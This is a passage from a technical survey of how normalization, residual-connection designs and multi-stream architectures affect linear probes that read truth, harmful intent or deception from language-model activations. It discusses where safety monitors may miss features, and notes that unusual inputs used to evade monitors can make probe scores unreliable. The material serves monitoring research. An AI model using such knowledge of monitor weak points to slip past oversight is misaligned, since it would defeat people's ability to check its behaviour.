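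The activation function also affects the outcome of training. Networks with the error function end close to the linear prediction when the function is nearly linear over the range in use. With ReLU, the outcome depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. When the targets contain no product term, a linear network always ends at α = 1. Under some further symmetry assumptions, a leaky ReLU network does so only if ν_x is at most 1 + 4ω/(1 − ω)², which is 1 for ordinary ReLU and 9 for ω = 0.5. In a ReLU network with ν_x far above that limit, α approaches −1, and a probe fitted to red objects would tend to classify blue squares as circles and blue circles as squares.

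The weakening effect also appeared in trained transformers, which the theory does not describe. Yang and colleagues removed the nonlinear function from the feed-forward network just before the point of measurement in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google. They tested 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each, and the abstraction score rose for all 18. Probes generalized at least as well as before for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, the same change improved or preserved the score for shape at every layer.

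## Experiments on normalization

Normalization, like the feed-forward networks in a transformer, is nonlinear, because it divides each activation by a measure of that activation's own length. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* that a network containing only linear layers and LayerNorm can classify any m examples under any labelling. The network has three neurons per layer and a number of layers at most proportional to m. In principle, normalization could therefore make a feature linearly readable, just as the product x₁x₂ did for XOR. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a small transformer in which normalization makes truth linearly readable.

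### Why a model would track truth

Each training sequence had four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In the example "France, Paris, Churchill, British", "France" stands for "the capital city of France" and "Churchill" for "Churchill's nationality". Each subject has one correct attribute. In a fraction ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. "True" therefore means only that the attribute is the one that usually follows the subject in the training data.

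A model that has memorized the facts can use the first pair to predict the last token better. Suppose there are A possible attributes, where A is very large. A model that ignores the first pair does best by giving the correct final attribute a probability of about ρ and spreading the remaining 1 − ρ over the others. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token, is −ln ρ on true sequences and ln A − ln(1 − ρ) on false ones. A model that checks the first pair knows which kind of sequence it is in, so its loss is 0 on true sequences and ln A on false ones. On average it saves

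−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The saving is 0.69 when half the sequences are true, but only 0.056 when 99% are.

This incentive exists only if false statements tend to occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such clustering in news articles where each event was labeled by whether it happened. About 2.1% of the events were labeled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because an event can have this label without the article making a false statement, as when it correctly reports that a meeting did not take place.

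### How rescaling exposes a mismatch

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer and no feed-forward network. Attention is fixed to average equally over each token and all earlier tokens. Every subject and attribute has its own input coordinate e and output coordinate u, and the unembedding reads u. One more coordinate marks each position in the sequence.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained the value matrix W, it developed a regular pattern. With all coefficients set to 1, the pattern is

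W e(x) = −e(x) + u(g(x))

W e(y) = e(g⁻¹(y)) − u(y)

where g(x) is the correct attribute of subject x, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which attribute y belongs. For "France", the matrix subtracts France's input coordinate and adds the output coordinate of "Paris". For "Paris", it does the reverse. The two results cancel, so their sum is zero.

If "Rome" follows "France", the sum is −e(France) + e(Italy) + u(Paris) − u(Rome). Nothing cancels, and the squared length is 4. Attention then averages over two tokens, which halves the vector and divides its squared length by four. Finally, the residual connection adds the attribute's own vector, which consists of its input coordinate and the position coordinate and has a squared length of 2. (The matrix also adds terms for the positions, but these cancel when their coefficients are equal.)

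| At the attribute token | France, Paris | France, Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the attended part, before averaging | 0 | 4 |
| The same, after averaging | 0 | 1 |
| Squared length of the whole vector | 2 | 3 |
| Position coordinate before normalization | 1 | 1 |
| Position coordinate after normalization | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |

Before normalization, the position coordinate is the same for both sequences. The false sequence has extra terms in other coordinates, which make its vector longer, so dividing by the vector's length leaves the true sequence with the larger position coordinate. A linear probe can then distinguish the two sequences from this coordinate alone, with a threshold of 0.64.

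Ravfogel and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that no linear probe in this construction can separate true from false at the attribute token if the model lacks normalization. With normalization, a separating probe exists for almost any values of the coefficients.

The first half of the theorem follows from the same kind of sum as in the XOR example. Before normalization, the vector is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute, so any linear probe's score has the form a(subject) + c(attribute). The scores of the true pairs, "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome", therefore add up to the same total as those of the false pairs, "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", so a linear probe cannot put both true pairs above its threshold and both false pairs below it.

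This argument holds only if attention is fixed and the model has no feed-forward network. Learned attention weights and the output of a feed-forward network can both depend jointly on the subject and attribute, so either could make truth readable by a linear probe without normalization. A quadratic probe would not need normalization either, because squared length is a quadratic function of the activation.

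The theorem also gives a formula for the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example:

δ = (1/(2√2)) · (1 − 1/√(1 + α² + β²))

where α and β are the coefficients for the input and output coordinates. With both equal to 1, the formula gives 0.149. The table gives half the difference between 0.707 and 0.577, which is 0.065. The two disagree because the proof leaves out the halving by attention when it calculates the lengths. With the halving restored, the formula becomes

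δ = (1/(2√2)) · (1 − 1/√(1 + (α² + β²)/4))

and gives 0.065. A cleverer probe could not reach 0.149, since the margin can never exceed half the distance between the two class averages, which is about 0.066 for 20 subjects. The error affects the size of the gap but not its existence.

The same cancellation helps the model predict the last token. At "Churchill", attention again includes the terms for the first pair. If they cancel, the vector is shorter, so normalization makes the score for "British" larger. If the first pair was "France, Rome", the output coordinate for "Paris" remains, and "Paris" and "British" get equal scores. The model is therefore more confident after a true pair, as Theorem 1 states.

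Normalization also helps create the pattern during training. The score for "Paris" after "France" is the output coordinate of "Paris" divided by the length of the whole vector. Gradient descent can raise this score by increasing that coordinate or by shrinking the others, including the input coordinate of "France". Shrinking the input coordinate produces the term −e(x), which later cancels against the term from "Paris". Ravfogel and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that three large gradient steps are enough to produce the whole pattern, up to small errors, in a version of the model without position coordinates.

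### What the trained models learned

In a more realistic version, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights, including the embeddings and attention. The main model had one layer and 256 dimensions. Its training data covered 512 subjects and attributes, and 99% of the sequences were true. They fitted probes to equal numbers of true and false sequences, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Probes could read whether a statement was true after RMSNorm but did no better than guessing before it. The attention head roughly averaged the vectors for the subject and attribute, as in the simplified model. Part of the cancellation came from the embeddings, since a subject and its correct attribute had approximately opposite values along the main direction of variation.

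The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. The linear code for truth appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after training on about a million sequences. At roughly the same time, the model began to assign lower probability to the correct final attribute on false sequences. A developer who had probed the model soon after it learned the facts would have concluded that it had no linear code for truth.

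The code appeared later when more of the training sequences were true, but it still appeared when 99.9% were true. It did not appear when all of them were true, although the simplified model with fixed attention had produced a code under that condition. When Ravfogel and colleagues let the simplified model learn its attention from only true sequences, it learned to attend only to the current token, so information about the first pair no longer reached the position where the model predicts the last token.

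These results come from comparing two points inside the same trained model, which is a weaker test than training one model with normalization and another without it. The tested models also normalize the residual stream itself after each addition, while most current models normalize only a copy. In those current models, a code created by normalization would reach a probe on the stream only if a later step wrote it back to the stream.

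The next experiment used CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements, such as where people were born or which language they speak. Ravfogel and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 5 and 9 layers on pairs of statements that were either both true or both false, using one type of fact at a time. The models again memorized the facts first, then developed a linear code for truth and became less confident on false sequences. By the end of training, truth was almost perfectly readable in the last hidden layer. But these models had feed-forward networks, which can also compare an attribute with a memorized fact, so the result does not show that normalization created the code.

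### Evidence from larger language models

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 8B behaves as their theory predicts. They asked the model to complete statements about the languages people speak. The probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. Linear probes separated true from false statements with more than 95% accuracy in all middle and late layers. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false statements.

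The experiment showed that Llama 3 8B represents truth along a linear direction and that moving activations along that direction changes the output. It did not test whether normalization produced this representation. A model could behave the same way if its feed-forward networks did the comparison.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for an effect of normalization in Pythia-6.9B but found no evidence that normalization itself made truth readable. Instead, the truth signal became clearer gradually over many layers. Its timing also differed from that in the small models, because it was already developing while the model was still memorizing facts. Between the checkpoints at training steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts the model could complete rose from 24% to 88%, and the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.59 to 0.83.

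Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as only one possible origin of linear truth codes, because large models have many layers and feed-forward networks, and natural text contains cues that they deliberately excluded from their four-token sequences. Real facts also constrain each other (a person who is alive cannot also be dead, for example), and false statements in real text are rarely random substitutions.

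If the mechanism were common in large models, an activation's length before normalization should carry some information about truth. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using one dataset on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. Probes given only this length stayed near chance at every layer. This is evidence against a strong link between length and truth in these models, although other influences on length could hide a weak one.

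Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a difference in activation length with another cause. They compared Llama 3 8B's activations for the subject of a question, such as "Barack Obama", before correct and wrong answers. When the model had no strong association between the subject and its wrong answer, the activations were up to 5% shorter than for correct answers. When the wrong answer came from a strong but misleading association, such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, they were about as long as for correct answers. Length therefore reflected whether the model was recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer was true. The study did not directly test Ravfogel and colleagues' mechanism, which compares a subject with an attribute already in the text.

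### Probing before or after normalization

A developer who wants to monitor a model must decide whether to normalize activations before fitting a probe. A linear probe can absorb every step of LayerNorm except the division, because only the division changes from token to token. If r is the size by which normalization divides, the normalized activation passes the probe's threshold when

w·(x/r) + b ≥ 0, which is the same as w·x + b·r ≥ 0

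Probing after normalization is like probing before it with a threshold proportional to the activation's size. If all activations are about the same size, where the probe is applied makes almost no difference.

In practice, probes have performed about equally well on activations from before and after LayerNorm. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to GPT-2 that reconstruct a sentence's grammatical structure from distances between its words' activations. At the best layer, the probes recovered 77.6% of the grammatical links before LayerNorm and 77.4% after. The difference exceeded 1.5 percentage points only at the deepest layers, where activation vectors become much longer.

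Aparin and Gaintseva's comparison is closer to safety monitoring because it includes truthfulness and toxicity. Probes on raw activations and probes on activations scaled to length 1 had nearly identical accuracy at every layer. This is unsurprising for six of the seven models, because their activation length at the last prompt token varied by only 6–9% around its average at the one layer for which the paper reports this variation. Gemma 2 9B is more informative, because its activation length varied by 53% and the two kinds of probe still had nearly identical accuracy.

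Activation length varies far more across all the tokens of a prompt than at the last token alone. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation across all tokens was 140% of the average, largely because the first few tokens have unusual lengths. An unusually long activation can produce an extreme score whatever its content, so a monitor that scores every token may have more reason to normalize than one that reads only the last. Agreement between probes at a single position does not show whether normalization matters when a monitor scores every token.

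Existing detectors normalize activations differently. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) measures how strongly the last token's activation points in a "harmful" direction at each layer. It first scales every activation to length 1 so that scores stay comparable as activations grow with depth. For its deception probes, *Telling FIBS* (2026) divides all activations at a layer by the same constant. This preserves their relative lengths, so a linear probe can represent the same functions as it could on the raw activations.

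### Models without LayerNorm

The most direct test of whether linear codes depend on normalization would be to remove it. Researchers have done this in GPT-2, though mainly to make the model easier to analyze. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) removed LayerNorm from the smallest version by fine-tuning it on 500 million tokens. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

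Baroni and colleagues made LayerNorm linear by dividing by a fixed average standard deviation instead of each activation's own. They removed the normalization steps one at a time, with further training in between, because removing them all at once ruined the model. On a filtered collection of text, the final models' loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparable model with LayerNorm.

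Later work achieved similar results with other methods. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a method that phases out all the normalization steps together and achieves a similar loss in several of the GPT-2 models. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), replacing all 25 normalization steps in a modified model of GPT-2's size raised the loss by only 0.009.

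Removing LayerNorm changed how the models represent confidence. GPT-2 contains "confidence neurons", which change the length of the final activation. Through normalization, this makes all the output scores larger or smaller together. Ravfogel and colleagues' small model adjusts its confidence in a similar way. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activity of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average, the loss rose in the original model but not in the version without LayerNorm, which was also overconfident.

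Removing LayerNorm also made the first token's activation much shorter. Its length reached about 3,600 in the original GPT-2 Medium but stayed between about 300 and 500 without LayerNorm, close to that of other tokens. The models without LayerNorm could become unstable on unusual inputs. The largest model's average loss on an unfiltered collection rose to 130, from 2.4 in the original, because of three texts out of 10,000. These contained characters, such as tabs, that were missing from the data used for the further training. If activations also become extreme on such inputs, a probe's scores could become unreliable, which matters because people trying to evade a monitor often use unusual inputs.

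No published test appears to compare how well linear probes for truth, harmful intent or deception work on these models and on the originals. The small rise in loss is only indirect evidence that the features remain. If a model stopped tracking truth in the four-token task with 99% true sequences, its loss at the last token would rise by only 0.056, so a safety-relevant feature could become unreadable with little effect on average loss.

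Baroni and colleagues have released the models needed for a first test. Each size of GPT-2 comes in three versions: the original, one without LayerNorm, and one that received the same amount of further training but kept LayerNorm. Fitting the same probes to all three would separate the effect of removing LayerNorm from that of the extra training. However, if linear probes could still read the features without LayerNorm, that might be only because the model learned to represent them linearly while it still had LayerNorm.

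To find out whether such codes can form without normalization, researchers would have to train a model without it from the start. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) shows that this is practical in several fields, including image recognition, speech and DNA modelling. Its models replace normalization with an S-shaped function of each coordinate and perform better than models with LayerNorm or RMSNorm. But that function is also nonlinear, so finding a linear code in such a model would show that the code can form without normalization, but not that it can form when the operation replacing normalization is linear.

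## Experiments that weaken or rewire residual connections

Linear codes may also depend on residual connections. Because of them, the activation after L layers is a sum:

x_L = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + … + F_L(x_{L−1})

Here F₁, F₂ and so on are the layers' computations, including their normalization steps. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes the common view of the stream as one shared vector that every layer reads from and writes to. If layer 3 adds a vector v whenever a text mentions weapons, v is still one of the terms in the sum at layer 30, so a probe that points along v should still detect it.

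Layers do not write in random directions, and a later layer could output −v and erase the feature. Random outputs would interfere much less. In 5,120 dimensions, 80 later outputs, each as long as v but pointing in a random direction, would together shift the probe's score by only about √(80/5120) = 0.125 times as much as v does.

John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, argues that the residual stream being a sum of layer outputs guarantees nothing useful. The stream is linear in those outputs, but each output is a nonlinear function of the ones before it. If someone adds a vector v at one layer, every later layer receives a different input and may respond unpredictably, so the final activation does not simply change by v. Hewitt points out that even a network without residual connections can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 for the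 latest layer and 0 for the others.

Those weights do make some difference to a probe. With a weight of 1, v stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, whereas with a weight of 0 it disappears unless every later layer reproduces it. Residual connections therefore make it easy to keep a feature, but they do not ensure that it stays readable. Hewitt allows that they may help training find functions in which additive changes carry through to later layers, but he asks researchers to show this by experiment instead of inferring it from the architecture. His objection counts against assuming that a probe fitted at one layer will work unchanged at another, though it does not affect a probe fitted and tested at a single layer.

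### Early probes on image networks

Alain and Bengio's experiments already suggested that features can become linearly readable without residual connections. They found that probes improved almost steadily with depth in both ResNet-50, which has residual connections, and Inception v3, which does not. Probes also improved at nearly every step through a small handwritten-digit recognition network without residual connections. Even before that network was trained, its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first ReLU.

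The ResNet-50 results also bear on whether residual layers refine a representation gradually or replace it at a few points. The network shrinks the image and increases the number of channels at three places, where a sudden change would be most likely. Between the first and last residual blocks, the probes' error fell by 63 percentage points. Only 10 of those came at the three places, and the rest came from blocks that added to a representation without changing its size.

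Another experiment showed that a shortcut can leave part of a network unused. Alain and Bengio built a digit classifier with 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added one connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned the task, but probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half, a problem that could not be seen from the falling training loss. A monitor attached to those layers would have failed even though the classifier worked.

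### Shortcuts that fade with depth

In *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) changed the strength of the residual connections. Their main model was a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in the missing pixels of partly hidden images. An encoder turns the visible parts into activations, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training uses no labels, so a probe for the object in the picture tests whether learning to reconstruct images also made that information readable.

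In their encoder, the shortcut's weight α falls steadily from layer to layer:

x_{l+1} = α_l x_l + F_l(x_l), with α_l = 1 − (1 − α_min) l/L

In an ordinary residual network, α is always 1. Zhang and colleagues set α_min to 0.6 in their main model, which had 12 layers with two shortcuts each, one around attention and one around the feed-forward network. The input is multiplied by all 24 shortcut factors, so its weight at the end of the encoder is about 0.002. The output of layer 6 has a weight of about 0.01, and the last layer's output keeps its full weight.

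On ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, linear-probe accuracy rose from 67.8% to 72.7%. A classifier that assigns each image the most common class among its nearest neighbours improved much more, from 27.4% to 63.9%. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained the whole network on the labels, accuracy fell slightly, from 83.6% to 82.9%. The fading shortcuts seem to have made the classes easier to read without making the network a better starting point for further training.

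The main comparison has a complication. The modified model also has connections from encoder layers to decoder layers, which the original lacks. They let the decoder obtain fine detail from early layers, so the end of the encoder need not preserve it. Experiments on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, show how much these connections matter:

| Change to the encoder | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|
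| None (baseline) | 76.5% |
| Layer outputs multiplied by √0.5 | 76.9% |
| Shortcuts and outputs both multiplied by √0.5 | 82.6% |
| Shortcut weights learned in training | 79.5% |
| Shortcut weights fading to 0.6 | 83.6% |
| Fading to 0.6, no encoder–decoder connections | 61.5% |

Fading the shortcuts without the extra connections made the classes much harder to read. With the extra connections, the gain came from weakening the shortcuts, since weakening only the layer outputs hardly helped. Zhang and colleagues also tested a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and already had such connections. Fading its shortcuts to 0.7 raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 72.8% to 76.1%, so the benefit does not depend on fading the shortcuts and adding the connections at the same time.

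### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary shortcuts keep sending pixel detail to deep layers, while fading ones encourage activations to vary along fewer directions. They measure this with the effective rank, whose usual form is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the total that belongs to the i-th singular value, a measure of spread along one direction. If the spread is equal over k directions and zero elsewhere, the effective rank is k. (Zhang and colleagues report the logarithm of this number.)

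Early in training, the models with weaker residual connections had lower effective rank and higher probe accuracy. This relationship became less regular later in training, and the evidence is a correlation across a few settings. Lowering the rank by removing directions can't create a linear boundary where none existed, because it only leaves a probe fewer directions to use. It could still help a probe generalize by removing details that vary within a class.

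Very low rank can accompany training failure. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the shortcuts from small image transformers made effective rank fall from about 39.7 at the first block to 11.3 at its lowest point. Of the models classified a quarter of the way through training, 11 of the 15 whose rank had recovered went on to succeed, but neither of the two whose rank remained low did. A low-rank layer may also discard a feature that a monitor needs.

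The result may not carry over to language models. They usually have no separate decoder to receive the details that fading shortcuts remove, so the same activations must support both an abstract judgement and an exact prediction of the next word. A safety-relevant feature may also depend on a detail such as the word "not", unlike the broad object classes in these tests. The training objective matters too. Zhang and colleagues note that their method does not easily extend to contrastive learning, which trains a network to give different images different activations and so favours activations of higher rank.

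### Removing the shortcuts

*Should We Skip Diffusion?* (Ji, Martens and Lucey, 2026) removed the residual connections around attention and the feed-forward network in a diffusion model's encoder. At both model sizes, linear probes for ImageNet classes did better on the new encoder than on the ordinary one, even though the new encoder was shallower.

In the ordinary encoders, probe accuracy was also lower at the output than at the best block, by 7.8 percentage points in the smaller model and 4.7 points in the larger one. Without residual connections, the differences were only 1.2 and 1.1 points. The new encoder's output is still a sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all its blocks, so adding layers together doesn't necessarily make the classes harder to tell apart. The drop in accuracy may come from passing the sum through further layers. However, Ji and colleagues also changed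 the starting weights to make training stable, which could account for part of the improvement.

Researchers can now train other transformers without residual connections. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) does this with special starting weights, a more elaborate optimizer and an adjustment to attention, in order to make models easier to compress. The paper reports that residual connections give activations heavy tails, where a few values become extremely large. Such values could dominate a probe's score, so residual connections might affect a monitor's false positives even where a feature stays readable.

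### Several streams or attention over layers

Developers of language models have mostly kept residual connections but changed how they work. In Zhu, Huang and colleagues' *Hyper-Connections* (2024), the model copies each token's starting vector into n parallel streams, often four. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and writes its output back to them in different amounts, while another set of weights mixes the streams with each other:

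X_{l+1} = M X_l + pᵀ F(r X_l)

X has one row per stream, r holds the reading weights, p holds the writing weights, and M is an n × n mixing matrix. These weights can change from token to token. Each stream has the usual width, so the layers themselves need about as much compute as before. At the end, the model sums the streams and passes the result to the final normalization and the unembedding. A mixture-of-experts model with hyper-connections trained 1.8 times as fast as a comparable model without them.

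Repeated mixing can make the streams grow or shrink uncontrollably. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* that the combined mixing matrices in a 27-billion-parameter model could amplify a signal about 3,000-fold. Their manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) prevent this by allowing no negative entries in M and making every row and column sum to 1.

This constraint has a useful consequence for probes. If s is the sum of the streams and c is the sum of the writing weights, then

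s_{l+1} = s_l + c F(r X_l)

The mixing matrix drops out because its columns sum to 1, so the sum s behaves like an ordinary residual stream, except that c scales each update. But the layer reads r X, a combination of the streams weighted by r, which can contain information that s lacks. For example, if one stream contains v and another contains −v, they cancel in s, but a layer that gives the two streams different reading weights still receives the feature.

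Attention residuals, introduced by the team behind the Kimi models, replace the running sum of layer outputs. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the team introduced them because an ordinary residual stream grows with depth and each layer's share of it shrinks. For example, if 100 layer outputs are orthogonal and equally long, each is only a tenth as long as their sum. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) adds that an early output remains in the sum, but a later layer cannot select it separately.

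In the full version, which *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, layer l receives

a_l = Σᵢ α_{l,i} vᵢ, with α_{l,i} proportional to exp(q_l · RMSNorm(vᵢ))

Here v₀ is the token's starting vector, the other vᵢ are the outputs of earlier layers, and q_l is a learned vector for layer l. The weights α sum to 1 and differ between tokens. A feature from layer 3 might have a weight of 0.3 at layer 10, 0.01 at layer 11 and 0.3 again at layer 12. A probe on the mixed input could then miss the feature at layer 11 even though the model still stores it. Probing the stored output of layer 3 would avoid this problem.

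Storing every layer's output takes memory, so a block version sums the outputs within each block of layers and lets later layers attend to those sums. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses blocks of four transformer layers.

These designs are already in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models with mHC, and Kimi K3 has attention residuals, as Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *DepthBench* (2026). Tencent's Hy4-preview and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also have four streams or branches, according to Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*

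### How similar neighbouring layers are

Wang and colleagues compared ten designs, training them on the same text with about 400 million parameters each. To measure how much an activation x changes on the way to a later activation y, they used the angular distance

(1/π) arccos( x·y / (|x||y|) )

which is 0 when the two point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions. For models with several streams, they joined the four streams into one long vector. For attention residuals, they measured the mixed input.

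| Design | How activations change with depth |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer (the usual placement) | Layers become broadly similar |
| Normalization before and after each layer | Broadly similar |
| Normalization before, scaled down with depth | Broadly similar |
| Normalization of the stream after each addition (KEEL) | Broadly similar |
| Hyper-connections | Larger, uneven changes |
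| mHC | Moderately uneven changes |
| Full attention residuals | Larger, uneven changes |
| Block attention residuals | Small changes within a block, sharp ones between blocks |

Moving the normalization step changed this pattern less than rewiring the residual connections did. However, Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate for all the models in this comparison and found that the learning rate strongly affects the activations.

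Angular distance measures how similar two activations are, not whether a linear probe can read a feature from them. If a layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁), every new activation is at right angles to the old one, but a probe whose weights are rotated the same way gives the same scores as before. Conversely, a layer could erase a feature that makes up 1% of an activation's length, and the angular distance would be only about 0.003.

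Similarity between activations matters when someone reuses a probe without refitting it. If two activations are almost identical in direction and length, a probe's score can't differ much between them. Moving a probe by one layer should therefore be safer in an ordinary transformer than across a block boundary in a model with attention residuals.

In other tests that are closer to probing, Wang and colleagues applied the unembedding to intermediate layers and compared the resulting predictions with the final ones. In the ordinary transformer, the predictions steadily approached the final result. With hyper-connections, they also changed smoothly but remained further from the final result in earlier layers. With full attention residuals, they changed less regularly. A fitted probe might still read features that the unembedding misses.

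Models with block attention residuals gave almost no weight to what the current block had computed until the first block was complete, so each layer's input was almost entirely the token's starting vector. In a 32-layer model, this lasted for the first eight layers. A probe on the mixed input there would recover the identity of the current word but very little of its context, even if the layers' stored outputs contained more.

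### Where to attach a probe when there are several streams

A model with several streams has no single residual activation for a probe to read. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, has four streams with 4,096 dimensions each, which gives four main options:

| What the probe reads | Number of weights | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | 4,096 | Misses features stored only in other streams |
| The sum of the streams | 4,096 | Misses features that cancel |
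| The mixture that the next layer reads | 4,096 | Misses features to which that layer gives little weight |
| All four streams, joined end to end | 16,384 | Can memorize more of its training examples |

A linear probe on the four joined streams can reproduce any linear probe on a single stream or on their sum, because it can set some weights to zero or use the same weights for all four. It may not reproduce a probe on the mixture that the next layer reads, because the mixture's weights depend on the token and the probe's weights are fixed. A probe on the joined streams also has four times as many weights as a probe on one stream, which makes controls for memorization more important.

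How much a probe would miss by reading only one stream seems to vary between models. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, studied small models with a variant of mHC. They trained crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features across the streams without labels, and assigned each feature to the stream where its vector was longest. From layer 4 onwards, one stream was assigned most of the features. That stream also had the largest activations, which may have made its feature vectors longer, so the result does not prove that the other streams lack those features.

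Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern in the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The average cosine similarity between streams was about 0.40 after the first layer, so the streams were far from identical. Layers read mainly from streams 0 and 1 in the first half of the network and from streams 2 and 3 in the second half. A monitor that always used stream 0 would follow the layers' main input only in the first half.

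The streams in this model also exchange little information after the midpoint. When Zhao and colleagues stopped all mixing in layers 22–42, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 1.9%, compared with 41% when they stopped it in the earlier layers. A feature written to one stream late in the network may therefore never reach the others.

Even similar streams may not be interchangeable. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained an open mHC model with 781 million parameters and set two streams at a time to zero. They then restored one and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. Streams 1 and 3 had similar representations in the middle layers, but when both were set to zero, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage on average, while restoring stream 1 repaired 67%. Peng and colleagues point out that most interpretability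 methods assume a single stream.

These studies measure how models use their streams, but they do not show how accurately a probe could detect truth or harmful intent. The models released by Wang and colleagues would allow a direct comparison, because they share training text but differ in their residual connections and normalization. Researchers could fit the same probes to each model and, for the multi-stream models, compare probes on one stream, on the sum of the streams, and on all four concatenated. Models this small may represent deception poorly, so simpler features such as topic or the truth of common facts would be a better first test.

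## Side-by-side tests of attention, state-space and recurrent models

Residual connections carry information up through the layers at a single token, while attention or a running state carries it from earlier tokens to later ones. When a monitor's probe reads only the last token of a prompt, a harmful request near the start can change its score only if some layer has carried information about the request forward to that token.

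### What reaches the token being read

Attention selects information when the model uses it, so at the last token the model can still retrieve a request from 5,000 tokens earlier. The main risk is dilution, because the attention weights sum to 1. If the request's key scores 5 points above each of 4,999 others, it gets only 3% of the weight, compared with 82% if it scores 10 points above them.

With a state of fixed size, the selection happens in advance, as the model reads the request. Written out in more detail than before, Mamba's update rule is

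h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t u_t

where A is negative and fixed after training, and the step size Δ_t depends on the current token. Suppose A is −1 for some entry of the state. A step of 3 erases 95% of what the entry held and writes the new input strongly. A step of 0.001 keeps 99.9% and writes almost nothing, yet 5,000 such steps in a row would still leave less than 1% of the original content.

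Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, measured this loss by training a second Mamba model to reconstruct a text from the first model's final state. For Mamba-130M, the overlap between text and reconstruction (100 is perfect) was 98.6 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. In news text, its reconstructions left out 50.8% of the numbers, compared with 22.7% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Losses were also higher for text in African American Vernacular English, so a monitor that reads the state might work less well for some users. The paper's main text and a figure caption contradict each other on whether more is lost from early or late tokens.

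Reconstructing a text is much harder than recognizing that it is harmful, and a better decoder might recover more, so these figures are not estimates of probe accuracy. They do suggest that architectures are most likely to differ on long texts. Most of the comparisons below use short texts, so they don't test this.

### Five architectures trained on the same tasks

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compares different architectures trained on identical data, the kind of experiment Belinkov recommended. (This is not the Jiang who studied gradient descent.) The models are a transformer, Mamba, its successor Mamba-2, and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU, in which learned gates control how much of the state to overwrite. All have four layers and 128-dimensional activations. The transformer and the two Mamba models have about 830,000 parameters each, and the main versions of the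 LSTM and GRU have fewer.

At every token, the models had to give the current value of a running quantity:

- Parity is whether the number of 1s so far is odd. It extends the XOR example from two bits to as many as 40, so no linear probe can read it from the bits themselves.
- Permutation is the current order of three objects after a series of swaps and rotations.
- Depth is the number of brackets currently open. It equals openings minus closings, so it is a linear function of the two counts.

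Jiang fitted a logistic regression probe at each layer and rescaled each probe's accuracy so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over four training runs.

| Model | Parity, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Depth, layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
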